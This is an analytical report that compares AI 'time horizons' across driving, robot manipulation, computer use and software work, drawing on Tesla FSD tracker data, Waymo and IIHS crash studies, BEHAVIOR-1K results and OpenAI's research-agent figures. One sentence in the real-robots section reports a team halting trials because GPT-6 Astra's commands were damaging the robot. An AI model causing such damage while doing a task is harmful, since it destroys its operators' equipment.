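Version 14.1 stands out because Tesla gave it only to a small early-access group. Version 14.2 went to about 1.5 million cars with a free trial, and the figure fell by more than 80%. To test whether inexperienced drivers caused the fall, Roth left out everyone with fewer than 50 miles, but this changed the share of drives without a critical intervention by at most half a percentage point. The 17 drivers with usable data for both versions 13 and 14 did slightly better on 14, so the software probably did not get worse overall.

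Roth attributes the peak to a small sample of unusually easy trips and estimates the true figure for version 14 at 1,500 to 2,000 miles. This is plausible, but part of the evidence is wrong. Roth describes the confidence interval for version 14.1 as extremely wide, but in the code behind the chart it runs only from 9,138 to 9,388 miles.

The choice of which interventions to count can reverse the trend. Between versions 14.2 and 14.3, the share of drives without any intervention fell from 83% to 65%, while the share without a critical intervention stayed at 99%. A horizon based on critical interventions grew slightly, but one based on all interventions would have more than halved if the drives were about equally long. METR mentions only disengagements when describing its method, so its series may not match the one in the table.

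Tesla has since given drivers a reason not to intervene. According to Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v14.3.3 (2026.14.6.6) adds a new FSD intervention-free live streak counter*, the car now displays the miles since the last intervention. InsideEVs' *Critics Slam Tesla's Gamification Of FSD As Driver Hits 25,000-Mile Streak* reports that some drivers let the car break minor rules to preserve a streak, or stop the car in ways that don't end it, such as pressing the park button.

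At an average of one critical intervention per 1,750 miles, a driver would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of covering 25,000 miles without one. The driver who did this may have used easier roads than the average driver in the tracker, or tolerated mistakes that others would have corrected. He posted a video in which his car drove through a do-not-enter sign.

### California's disengagement reports

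For years California has required companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads to report how far they drove and how often someone took over. These official figures are hard to compare between companies, because each company chooses its own test routes and largely judges for itself which takeovers were necessary for safety. A company that seeks out difficult streets to find faults can report more interventions per mile than one that repeats an easy route, even if its cars drive better.

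The reports also cover testing but not driverless services open to the public, so a company can drop out of them as it improves. They exclude FSD in private cars because the state treats it as driver assistance. According to Clubic's *Tesla repousse la conduite autonome non supervisée à 2027*, Tesla still puts a safety driver in every car of its San Francisco Bay Area taxi service because it does not want to give its data to the state's vehicle authority.

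Roth says, without giving a source, that Waymo had reached about 30,000 city miles between interventions when it removed its safety drivers. At 30 mph, that would be a 50% horizon of about 690 hours and a 99% horizon of 10 hours.

### Counting crashes when nobody is driving

A driverless service has no driver interventions to count. Remote staff may still help the car, but nobody on board can correct a mistake, so its failures appear as blocked roads, near misses and crashes. Researchers therefore compare crashes per mile, which they can also estimate for human drivers.

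The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research institute of US car insurers, did this for Waymo's driverless miles in four cities from 2021 to 2024. The main difficulty was that self-driving companies must report even slight contact, while people often don't report a scrape. Researchers read the crash reports and kept only the crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police, which left 22% of 736 crashes across all companies, according to Carrier Management (2026). Waymo, the only company with mileage data, had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles.

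That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, Smart Cities Dive reports. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), but the difference varied widely by city. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

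Waymo publishes its own, larger comparison, which covers 271 million driverless miles in five cities to the end of June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* explains that the human figures come from police reports, and that Waymo raises the number of injury crashes by 32% to account for unreported ones. A smaller correction would shrink Waymo's advantage. Waymo also says its cars avoided 55 serious crashes, which implies that they had only about three, and they have not yet driven enough miles to compare deaths alone.

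Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average human driver may be distracted and have an old car, so the comparison may show the value of automatic emergency braking more than the quality of the self-driving software. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, adds that such totals can understate unusual failures and traffic jams. These objections apply more to claims about why Waymo is safer than to the finding that its cars crash less often than the traffic around them.

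The conversion formula also works on crash rates. At 30 mph, the IIHS rates give a 50% horizon of about 5,700 hours for human drivers and 18,000 hours for Waymo, or roughly three and nine working years. The 99% horizons are about 80 hours for human drivers and 260 for Waymo. These figures aren't directly comparable with METR's Tesla estimate, because crashes are far rarer than moments when a driver feels the need to take over.

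Converting distance between interventions into distance between crashes would require knowing what share of interventions prevent a crash. Roth divides Tesla's claim of 5.3 million miles between major collisions by the tracker's miles between critical interventions, and estimates about 2,700 critical interventions for every major crash. But those collisions happened while drivers were supervising and correcting the car, so the ratio doesn't show how often the car would have crashed on its own.

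Tesla's *Article 39* compares supervised FSD with manually driven Teslas that have the same kind of active safety features, which avoids one common flaw, and it still reports 40 to 69% fewer major collisions with FSD. This result also measures the car and driver together. With 1,750 miles between critical interventions, the software alone would match the human crash rate in the IIHS study only if no more than about one in 140 of those interventions prevented a crash that people would report.

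### Tesla's driverless miles

Tesla also runs a driverless service, which reached Dallas and Houston in April 2026 and three Florida cities in July, according to stol.it's *Musk konzentriert sich auf Roboter und autonomes Fahren*. In September, Tesla added the Cybercab, a two-seater without steering wheel or pedals, in Austin. Tesla's cars had covered nearly two million driverless miles by the company's October results, MundoNow's *Tesla promete millones de robotaxis mientras su ganancia cae* (2026) reports. Most of this driving is at low speed and away from motorways. In October, Tesla was still only planning to add faster roads, more kinds of weather and round-the-clock service, according to ABC Color's *Tesla prevé ampliar su flota de robotaxis a millones de vehículos* (2026).

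In July, Tesla's head of AI claimed "zero notable incidents" in more than 380,000 of these miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Even if that meant no reportable crashes, it would be weak evidence, because human drivers at the crash rate in the IIHS study would average 1.5 crashes over the same distance and have about a one-in-five chance of having none.

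Another published figure is much worse but no more reliable. Sina Auto's *特斯拉FSD行驶里程破百亿英里* (2026) counts 14 reported crashes in about 800,000 miles up to February 2026 and calls this four times the human rate. If only 22% of those crashes were serious enough for a police report, as in the IIHS sample, about three remain, which is close to the human rate. Three crashes are also too few to rule out a rate well below the human one or more than twice as high. A person must have supervised more than half of those miles, since Tesla had driven only about 380,000 unsupervised by July.

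### Whether the slow trend has held

Tesla's horizon has grown faster since METR's estimate, but almost all of the gain came in one step. Roth fits a doubling time of 0.97 years to six versions, but some of the dates are wrong. The code for the fit dates version 13.2.9 to mid-2024, a year before its release, and version 12.6.4 to mid-2023, although Tesla was still working on 12.5 in autumn 2024.

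If version 13.2.9 is dated to its May 2025 release, Roth's own mileage figures give two different growth rates. The distance between critical interventions rose from 128 miles in early 2022 to 395 miles for version 13.2.9, doubling about every two years, which is not far from METR's 20 months. A year later, the distance for version 14.3 was 1,750 miles, which means it had doubled about every six months. On METR's trend, it would have been about 600 miles.

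The share of drives with a critical intervention follows the same pattern. It fell from 13.9% in June 2022 to 5.1% in June 2025, halving about every 25 months, and then to 1.8% in May 2026, halving about every seven months. But the share was lowest in December 2025, at 0.8%, and had more than doubled by May. The monthly values are noisy, and the streak counter may make later data look better than they should. From early 2022 to spring 2026, the horizon doubled about every 14 months, which is faster than METR's estimate for driving but slower than its estimates for software.

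A forecast from these data depends almost entirely on which period's trend it extends. Roth calculates that FSD needs a 25-fold improvement to reach the intervention rate at which Waymo removed its safety drivers, and expects this around 2031. With one doubling every 20 months, FSD would get there in 2034, and with one every six months, in late 2028. Tesla did not wait for that improvement before removing safety drivers, because a car that stays on slow streets in a few districts does not need to match the average for all roads.

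Nobody has published a doubling time for Waymo. A copy of its safety page from February 2026 lists 0.74 injury crashes per million miles, and its figures to June imply about 0.7. Both are averages over all miles since the service began, so they would hide a recent improvement. Comparing successive reports would isolate the newest 50 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have about 35 injury crashes over those miles, enough to detect a halving but not a smaller change. The rate also cannot keep falling forever, because better software can do little about a driver behind who fails to brake. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

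## Measuring horizons for robots that handle objects

For self-driving cars, driving time could be used as an estimate of how long a human would take. But robots that open drawers or fold clothes work at a different speed from people, so researchers have to time people separately, and almost nobody has done so for the tasks that robots attempt.

### By hand or by remote control

Developers usually train robots on demonstrations, in which a person often operates the same robot by remote control. The length of these demonstrations may be the only record of how long a person takes. If a person puts the dishes away in two minutes by hand but needs eight minutes when operating a robot, a robot that succeeds in half its attempts has a horizon of two minutes based on the time by hand and eight based on the remote-control time. The time by hand shows how much human work the robot could take over,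 while the remote-control time can be used to compare its software with a person using the same arms and grippers.

If remote control made every task four times as long, the doubling time would be the same on both scales. But it probably slows delicate work, such as picking up a coin, more than it slows carrying a box, so the order of tasks by length may differ between the two scales.

Robotics papers also use "long-horizon" for tasks with many steps, even when a person could do them quickly. On the CALVIN benchmark, a robot receives a chain of instructions, and its score is the number it completes in order before its first mistake (*Robotic Manipulation via Imitation Learning*, 2025). Roboticists may call a chain of five instructions long-horizon even if each takes a person three seconds, which makes it a 15-second task on METR's scale. Sanding a table, by contrast, might take an hour but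 involve little more than one repeated motion.

### RLBench in METR's comparison

The only robot-arm benchmark in METR's July 2025 comparison was RLBench, which tests a simulated arm on tasks such as opening a drawer. METR used 18 of its tasks, estimated human time from the length of the demonstrations, and took the robots' scores from a public leaderboard. In its written findings, METR gave no horizon or doubling time for RLBench, only the general result that progress was not clearly slower than exponential in any domain.

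This is weak evidence about robots. A motion-planning program generates RLBench's demonstrations, so their length doesn't measure how long a person would take. The tasks last seconds, and the systems on the leaderboard had trained on demonstrations of the same 18 tasks they were tested on. METR also had to assume the slope of the curve relating success to task length. With that slope, if every task takes five seconds, raising the score from 50% to 95% lengthens the horizon from five seconds to two and a half minutes, although the robot has never attempted a task as long as one minute.

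### Household chores in simulation

The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a yearly contest, has much longer tasks. They come from BEHAVIOR-1K, a collection of 1,000 simulated household activities, and range from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. A simulated robot with wheels and two arms has to move through a house and leave everything in the required state. The contest had 50 tasks in 2025 and 100 in 2026. For each task, the organisers provide 200 demonstrations by people operating the robot remotely. The demonstrations average 6.6 minutes for the 2025 tasks and 5.9 minutes for the 2026 tasks.

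The contest ranks teams by Q-score, which gives credit for each goal the robot achieves, but a horizon has to be calculated from full successes. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 winner fully completed 12.4% of its attempts on the private test and the 2026 winner 48.2%. The paper's own system came second in 2026 with 41.2%.

The table converts full success rates into horizons with METR's formula, treating every task as if it were of average length. The first two rows give the fairest comparison between the years because they use the same 50 tasks.

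| System | Tasks | Full success | Horizon if β = 0.6 | Horizon if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 winner | 50 older tasks, public test | 11.2% | 36 seconds | 1.6 minutes |
| He and colleagues, 2026 | Same 50 tasks, public test | 38.1% | 3.8 minutes | 4.7 minutes |
| 2026 winner | All 100 tasks, private test | 48.2% | 5.4 minutes | 5.6 minutes |

The current horizon is fairly clear, because the best system, the 2026 winner, scored close to 50% on simulated chores that take a remote operator five to six minutes. If people were five times faster by hand than by remote control, its horizon would be about one minute of ordinary human work.

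The growth rate is much less certain. The teams reported on the first two systems about eleven months apart, so the horizon doubled every 4 months if the slope is 0.6 and every 7 months if it is 1. At METR's cut-off slope of 0.25, the doubling time would be less than two months. The scores probably understate the progress, because the robots' time limit fell from twice the average human time in 2025 to one and a half times in 2026.

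He and colleagues list success rates for all 100 tasks but only the average human time, so the slope can't be measured from their report alone. Times for each task do exist, because the organisers set each task's time limit from the average length of its demonstrations. *RoboHarness* (2026), a study of an AI agent that controls the robot, lists the 2025 limits for ten tasks. Anyone with the full list could fit a slope without running new experiments.

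The evidence on whether longer chores are harder is mixed. He and colleagues compared execution times on 60 tasks that two versions of their system had both completed at least once. Demonstrations of those tasks average 313 seconds, which implies an average of about 409 for the other 40, so longer tasks may be somewhat harder. But their system did better at cooking hot dogs, with 26 successes in 30 attempts, than at turning on the radio, with 20 in 30. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025), the report of the 2025 winners, uses turning on the radio as an example of a simple task and cooking hot dogs as an example of a complex one.

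Larchenko and his co-authors give a reason to expect robots to do worse on longer tasks. Small errors add up over thousands of control steps, and the robot never saw how to recover from a mistake because its training data contained only successful demonstrations. Those demonstrations also cannot be used to estimate how often people fail, which is needed for METR's correction of human times.

All of these horizons are for chores the robots were trained on. The 2025 winners replaced written instructions with a learned code for each of the 50 tasks, since the contest includes no new tasks. Agents on METR's software tasks, by contrast, receive written instructions for work that, at least in principle, developers have not trained them on step by step.

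General AI models are starting to control the simulated robot too. He and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-6 Astra completed 37% of the 100 tasks, with one attempt each. It first received instructions that its developers had prepared from the demonstrations. Preparation and execution took more than 400 minutes per task on average. The contest's time limit counts simulated time, so a robot that moved only while the model was not thinking would still pass.

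Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, gave 14 tasks to GPT-6 Astra and the rest to a learned control system. On those 14, Astra's Q-score was 0.639 and the learned system's was 0.108. The team had picked these tasks because Astra did better on them in trials, so the gap is much larger than it would be on randomly chosen tasks.

### Real robots

Results on real robots rarely include how long a person takes to do the same task, and most of the longest runs come from companies' own reports. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, February 2026) reviewed this evidence for Epoch AI. The table shows some of the clearer results.

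| Task | Company | Success rate | Time compared with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding napkins | DYNA Robotics | 99.4% | 1.7 times as long |
| Sorting parcels for an hour | Figure | About 95% | 4 times as long |
| Threading shoelaces | ByteDance | 83% | 5 times as long |
| Folding harder clothes, such as jeans | Physical Intelligence | 75% | At least 10 times as long for jeans |

DYNA's robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without anyone intervening, which is the best evidence of long operation without help. The method used for driving would convert this to a 50% horizon of at least five and a half hours, because a day without an intervention suggests that interventions occur at least eight hours apart on average (at 95% confidence).

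But on METR's scale, 850 napkins are one short task done 850 times. The robot took about 100 seconds per napkin, so a person would need about a minute. The run shows 99.4% success on a one-minute task. The robot did nothing longer, so the run can't show at what task length its success rate would fall to 50%. Driving is different because new situations keep coming up, while the napkins are all much alike.

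Commercial warehouse robots are at least as reliable on simple picking. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that success rates exceed 99% and may reach 99.9%. Amazon's picking robot, Vulcan, calls for a person in the rare cases it cannot handle, but the review gives no rate for these calls. Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots worked eight-hour shifts for more than six months, with remote operators stepping in for many unusual situations. Without the number of interventions, the length of a shift is weak evidence of what the robots did by themselves.

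Academic papers usually report their trials more precisely, but their tasks are short. *Tri-Manual Visuomotor Imitation Learning of Robot Policies* (2026) reports 25 attempts at each of six tasks. With the better training method, the robot succeeded in 129 of 150 attempts. It hung up a towel in 19 of 25 attempts, taking 84 seconds on average when it succeeded. With so few attempts, the true success rate on the towel task could be from about 55% to 90%. The 84 seconds are also the robot's time, whereas a time horizon is based on how long a task takes a human.

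### A doubling time without human times

METR's RLBench entry appears to be the only published time horizon fitted to robot manipulation. The closest other attempt, *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026), follows METR's method for drawing a trend line but measures something other than a time horizon.

Nine general AI models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, controlled a real robot with two arms. Their six tasks included stacking bowls, putting a cap on a pen and storing objects in a safe. Each model made 20 attempts per task in each of its settings, with at most 40 actions per attempt. The score for an attempt was the share of the task the model completed. For example, putting one of three objects into the safe earned 25%, and closing the lid on all three earned 100%. GPT-6 Astra graded the attempts from video.

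Leet and colleagues then plotted the average scores of the record-setting models against their release dates. Between July and October 2026 the average score doubled every 53.9 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 36.1 to 59.5 days. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 48.4%.

This doubling time cannot be compared with the doubling times of time horizons. A horizon can keep doubling, but a score cannot exceed 100%, so this trend could continue for only about eight more weeks after the latest record. The score also gives partial credit, and Leet and colleagues found that the strongest models made consistent partial progress but rarely finished a task. Nobody timed people on the tasks, so a rise from 24% to 48% cannot be converted into an increase in time horizon.

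The estimate is also based on four months of data from a few models. Gemini 4 Argon beat Opus 5.5 by just 0.13 points. In the 55% of resampled results where Gemini 4 Argon did not set a record, the doubling time was typically about 42 days.

The 40-action limit also affects the scores. Most models kept making progress until they ran out of actions, so their scores partly measure efficiency. Higher-scoring models were not necessarily faster. Gemini 4 Argon, the top scorer, was the slowest, at 7.1 completed steps per hour. The best rate rose from 12.4 in July to 54.4 in September, still more than a minute per step.

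Other tests of the same kind gave very different results. Leet and colleagues cite one study in which GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight set-ups with real robot arms, though attempts took tens of minutes. Another team stopped after 33 trials because Astra's commands were damaging the robot.

### Why the results are hard to combine

Most robots in Rivière and Denain's review take three to ten times as long as a person. A time horizon ignores the AI's own speed, which suits a robot that folds laundry while its owner is out, but many physical tasks depend on timing. *Roboclock*, a 2026 benchmark, has 60 tasks in which robots must act at the right moment or keep up a certain pace. It reports that one group of models physically completed 14.8% of the tasks, but only 10.0% in time. When the models' computing time also counted, the figure fell to 3.8%.

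In *Action Windows Are Inherently Temporal* (2026), human operators scored 85.4% on a benchmark of time-sensitive tasks, while automated methods struggled unless the clock ran more slowly while they computed. One task gives the robot about a quarter of a second to catch a falling ruler. This would be one of the shortest tasks on a time-horizon scale, yet it is far harder for a slow system than many chores that take minutes.

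The hardware and the room also affect the results, so a horizon measured in one laboratory describes the robot and room used there. In Leet and colleagues' experiment, the robot had to stand up bottles that lay near the limit of its reach. In six of 180 attempts the models stood up one bottle, and they never stood up two. With the bottles closer, the same models might have done much better. Rivière and Denain found that developers rarely show a robot working with new objects or in new places, although Physical Intelligence has tested laundry folding and tidying in unfamiliar homes.

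Shared tests would help, but companies mostly report results on tasks they chose themselves. He et al. list two projects that compare systems on real robots. RoboChallenge runs a common set of tasks, and RoboArena has people judge pairs of systems without knowing which is which. RoboArena's rankings, like programming-contest ratings, show which system is better but not how long a task it can do. Researchers could estimate a time horizon from RoboChallenge's tasks if they also timed people doing them by hand.

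## Explaining why horizons differ so much between domains

The shortest horizons are in computer use and robotic manipulation, where people work quickly with their eyes and hands. In spring 2025 the best AI systems had a horizon of about 100 minutes on software tasks and about two minutes on computer use. Researchers have attributed this fiftyfold gap to weaknesses in the AI systems, how fast people work, how developers train the systems and flaws in the measurements. Most of these explanations can be tested against results from 2026.

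### Misplaced clicks

METR suggested that computer-use agents might have poor tools for operating a screen. Earlier, OSWorld had found inaccurate mouse clicks, the most common error, in more than 75% of the 550 failed attempts it examined. The agents often described the right steps in comments in their code and then clicked in the wrong place, so OSWorld concluded that they planned well but executed badly.

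Accurate clicking would not have rescued all of these attempts, because an attempt with a bad click can also fail for another reason. Suppose that 75% of failures also contained a bad click for the best OSWorld system of spring 2025, which scored 42.5%. If accurate clicking had rescued all of those attempts, the score would have risen to about 86% and the horizon from 1.8 minutes to about 20, using METR's assumed slope of 0.6. If it had rescued only half of them, the horizon would have been about 5 minutes. The software horizon would still have been 5 times as long in the first case and 20 times as long in the second.

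Seeing and clicking do not seem to be the main obstacle for agents that use computers. The WebArena agents in METR's comparison read each page as text, yet their horizon was about as short as the horizon on OSWorld. METR acknowledged that poor tools might not explain this result.

Clicking also matters less than it did. Agents rarely failed on OSWorld 2.0 because they could not click, but the gap between computer use and software engineering stayed about as wide. Giving Claude Opus 4.6 the command line and ready-made instructions on the macOS benchmark lengthened its horizon more than fivefold by METR's formula. Much of the gain probably came from knowing the procedure, since the gain vanished on tasks that the instructions did not cover.

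### Taking in long material but acting badly

Before METR published its comparison, Kwa guessed from preliminary results that models were good at taking in long material and bad at acting coherently. If so, horizons should be long for questions about documents and short for tasks that require many actions in a row.

There is good evidence for the first half of this guess. Epoch AI notes that AI systems could already find information in texts that most people would need days to read, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.1% on a test that requires keeping track of very long artificial conversations. Results on video are weaker evidence than they first appeared, because METR found that a video's length is a poor predictor of how hard the questions about it are.

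METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes that agents often struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step. This was also true in software. METR's software tasks are long chains of command-line actions, and the best agents had a 50% chance of completing ones that take a person about 100 minutes. A general weakness at stringing actions together would have shortened that horizon too.

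The failures on OSWorld 2.0, such as forgotten instructions and unchecked work, suggest a narrower version of Kwa's guess. Agents may act coherently for longer when their mistakes are easy to notice. An agent can tell that something is wrong when a program crashes, but an expense claim with a missing receipt looks much like a complete one.

### The yardstick is human speed

A time horizon depends on how fast people are as well as on how capable the AI is. Multiplying two 100-digit numbers by hand takes 10,000 single-digit multiplications. At two seconds each, a person would need about five and a half hours, so any ordinary computer has a horizon of at least that length for long multiplication. A robot that always caught a falling ruler would have a horizon of only a fraction of a second, because the task takes a person no longer than that.

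Chess is the extreme case. Epoch AI reports an analysis by Tamay Besiroglu that gives chess engines of the early 1990s time horizons of hours or days, and modern ones horizons of decades. The analysis relies on a speculative link between chess ratings and human thinking time. Epoch AI thinks the figure for modern engines is probably false, since nobody has measured how well people play when they have years to think, but METR considers horizons of years plausible. Either way, a computer's chess horizon in the 1990s would not have shown how long a programming task it could do.

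Even in similar games, AI has surpassed people at very different times. METR points out that programs did so in chess in 1997, but in Go only in 2016 and in poker between 2017 and 2019.

The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that such scales cannot measure general capability. A measure of AI progress would need units that always stand for the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for heat, and the essay argues that no existing measure has them. If that is right, a fiftyfold gap between the horizons for programming and computer use means that the computer tasks on which AI has a 50% success rate take people one-fiftieth as long as the programming tasks on which it has that rate. It does not mean that AI is fifty times worse at using a computer.

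This explanation accounts for gaps in either direction, but it is hard to test because it can fit almost any result after the fact. It is more useful when combined with a count of what people do in each minute.

### Steps instead of minutes

People take many more actions per minute when they use a computer than when they solve a programming problem. The macOS timings from *OS-Omni* work out to one action every 1.9 seconds.

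Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a single mistake ruins the task. It then has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps in a row. In computer use, where a person takes one step every 1.9 seconds, 69 steps take a little over two minutes. If a programmer makes one important decision every two minutes, 69 decisions take 2 hours and 18 minutes. The agent is equally reliable at each step in both fields, but its software horizon is about 63 times as long. The 99% and the two minutes are invented, but the example shows that a gap of this size can arise even if the agent has no special weakness at computer use.

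It also predicts that the ratio will stay the same if agents become more reliable at every step in both fields. At 99.5% reliability per step, the agent would have a 50% chance of completing a task of about 138 steps, and both horizons would double. The ratio between the software and computer-use horizons did stay roughly the same between spring 2025 and autumn 2026.

METR used the same reasoning for video, where a longer film does not add steps to a question. This reasoning works less well for driving, which requires constant adjustments to steering and speed. Version 13.2 of Tesla's system still had a 50% horizon of 7.7 hours, because most of those adjustments are easy and the next one can correct a small error. The horizon therefore depends on the steps where a mistake ends the task, which are harder to count than clicks. Similarly, an agent that notices a wrong click and goes back has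 not failed the task, so this ability would lengthen its horizon.

Witkin lists several ways in which METR's tasks are easier than real work, as METR acknowledged. Very few of the tasks penalize a single error, and none involves other agents that might react to the AI's actions. Software agents may have long horizons partly because they can usually undo a bad step.

### Tasks that a computer can check

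Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a program can score, so horizons should be longer in mathematics and programming than in domains where success is a matter of opinion. The domains with the longest horizons in spring 2025 fit this pattern, since a computer can check answers in all of them.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives some evidence that AI improves faster in the areas companies train it for. It found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, which AI companies have deliberately targeted. It found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, and Epoch AI suggests that training had not focused on that kind of test. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a speed-up.

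OSWorld doesn't fit the simplest version of this explanation, because a script checks its tasks too. Developers could train agents on these tasks, but each attempt needs a virtual machine and a long series of screenshots, whereas an attempt at a mathematics problem needs only text.

*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering), by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, suggests that the missing factor may be how easily work can be checked. Easy checking helps both when the developer trains the model and when the model does the work. An agent can write its own tests, run them, fix what fails and repeat this until its budget runs out. Redwood Research therefore distinguishes tasks the AI can check itself from tasks that only the developer can check, and thinks the gap between these two kinds is much larger than the gap between the second kind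 and tasks that are hard for anybody to check. OSWorld probably belongs with the tasks that only the developer can check, because the agent never sees the script's result while it works.

Redwood Research estimates that the 50% horizon on programming tasks that agents can easily check and that need few new ideas is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, and considers more than 100 times plausible. The author had expected a factor of four. He thinks the horizon on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies is two or three times shorter than on METR's. If so, horizons would vary by a factor of 40 to 60 within programming alone, about as much as between software and computer use.

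These figures rest more on one researcher's judgment than on measurement. He spent an hour or two writing guidance, some of which he reused for other tasks, then tried agents on two programming projects that would take people 3 to 30 years. He estimates that each agent system did 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was low quality. That is impressive, but the projects were unfinished, so they would count as failures under METR's definition. He also drew on other demonstrations, including a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself.

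Another difficulty is that he forecast a 50% horizon of years to decades on these tasks for the end of 2026, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. If the 50% horizon is one working year and the 90% horizon one working day, the slope is about 0.28, barely above METR's cut-off for a meaningful horizon.

Redwood Research thinks better software around the agent would not close the gap, because METR's remaining unsolved tasks expose limits in the models themselves. On a machine-learning problem that people had already optimised heavily, the same set-up made only a few days' to a little over a week's worth of progress. It was poor at finding ideas and deciding which ones deserved more time.

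### METR's judgment tasks

In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues tested this weakness directly by including tasks that call for judgment and matter for automating AI research. Newsroom America describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR researchers scored, considering none useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

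Neither result can be converted into a horizon, because METR's formula sets no lower limit on the horizon when every attempt fails. Success on the first task also depended on the opinion of people who know exactly which evaluations their organisation needs, and a freelancer who had never worked at METR might have failed too. The philosophical task is better evidence because it compares models with people, although scoring an argument is also a matter of judgment.

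According to Newsroom America, Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is joining the University of California, Berkeley, told MIT Technology Review that the results on open-ended tasks did not surprise him. He welcomed the more creative tests but said much more work was needed.

Redwood Research suggests that judgment might fall further behind because, outside the fields where developers use reinforcement learning heavily, it may improve mostly through pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of data. The author guesses that pretraining progress is two to three times slower than AI progress overall. If software horizons doubled every 4 months and judgment horizons every 8 to 12 months, the gap between them would grow by a factor of 8 to 16 in two years. He thought faster pretraining in 2026 might remove some of these obstacles to better judgment.

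Some apparent failures of judgment may come from missing information. In an example from Epoch AI, an AI can write a good email replying to a job offer, but it doesn't know whether the person who got the offer wants the job or what they and the sender discussed last week. More training on checkable tasks would not supply those facts.

### How much of the gap comes from measurement

METR measured domains in different ways, and some of these differences make the gap between software and computer use look larger. Its software testers started without prior context, while the people in OSWorld's computer-use demonstrations may have known the steps in advance. The human times may therefore be too long for software tasks and too short for computer-use tasks.

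The table applies several changes to a gap of 50, one at a time. The factor of 2.3 is the systematic error from ErnestScribbler's reanalysis.

| Change | Gap between software and computer use |
|---|---|
| None | 50 times |
| Software testers took 2.3 times too long | 22 times |
| The same, and OSWorld's times are 2.3 times too short | 9 times |
| Replace METR's testers with specialists who are ten times faster | 5 times |
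| Use a slope of 1 for OSWorld instead of 0.6 | 43 times |
| Correct the software times for people who fail | 64 to 74 times |

The tenfold speed, the upper limit that Naam cites, is an extreme assumption here, because it makes programmers specialists but leaves OSWorld's times unchanged.

The last row works in the opposite direction, because METR corrected only OSWorld's times for people who fail. Combining this correction with the flatter effect of the slope and a 2.3-fold error on each side leaves a 10- to 12-fold gap. Using the tenfold figure for specialists instead leaves a gap of about sixfold. Measurement could therefore account for a factor of four or five under fairly unfavourable assumptions, and about eight or nine in the extreme case.

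The correction for failure affects mathematics more, raising the length of the longest AIME question from 24 minutes to 240. A model whose horizon is 100 minutes with the correction would have a horizon of at most 24 minutes without it. Removing the correction from OSWorld as well would shorten its horizon from 1.8 minutes to 1.3, so the ratio between the two horizons would fall from about 55 to 18 or less.

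The leading domains have similar horizons even though their human times came from different sources, so an error in one source could not explain why computer use trails all of them. An error in the computer-use times could, since every comparison uses them. But two annotators estimated times for OSWorld 2.0 independently of the original demonstrations, and the gap remains.

### The same spread inside one company

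Agents' success rates vary almost as much between types of job at a single AI company. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that agents succeeded on 79% of jobs monitoring training runs, 35% of those launching training runs and 25% of those writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users).

Other categories fall in between. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for August to October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments to train and evaluate models.

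All of these estimates come from jobs that researchers chose to give to coding agents, not from a fixed test. OpenAI warned that the mix of jobs may have changed as the models improved. For its September report, OpenAI sorted agents' work into six phases of AI research defined by Epoch AI, from choosing a direction to communicating results, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. High-level planning was rare in that work, so the rates include few of the jobs that need the most judgment.

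The Rundown AI reports that the September success rates also left out jobs with an uncertain outcome. If 40 of 100 jobs clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are unclear, leaving out the unclear ones gives a success rate of 50%. If all 20 had failed, the rate would be 40%. More than half of the successful jobs of four to eight hours in the September report involved human intervention, whereas TechRadar describes the November rates as covering work done without it. Naam notes that OpenAI changed its method between the two reports, so success may not be counted the same way in both.

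If all of these jobs took people equally long, METR's formula with a slope of 0.6 would put the agents' horizon for monitoring runs at 16 times their horizon for inference code. OpenAI's October success rates on shorter and longer tasks imply a flatter slope of about 0.46, which would raise the ratio to 39.

But the jobs probably differ in length. If checking on a run takes a person 10 minutes and writing serving code takes 2 hours and 40 minutes, a slope of 0.6 would explain the whole gap between 79% and 25%, and the horizon could be the same for both. Separating the effect of length from the effect of the kind of work would require success rates broken down by both.

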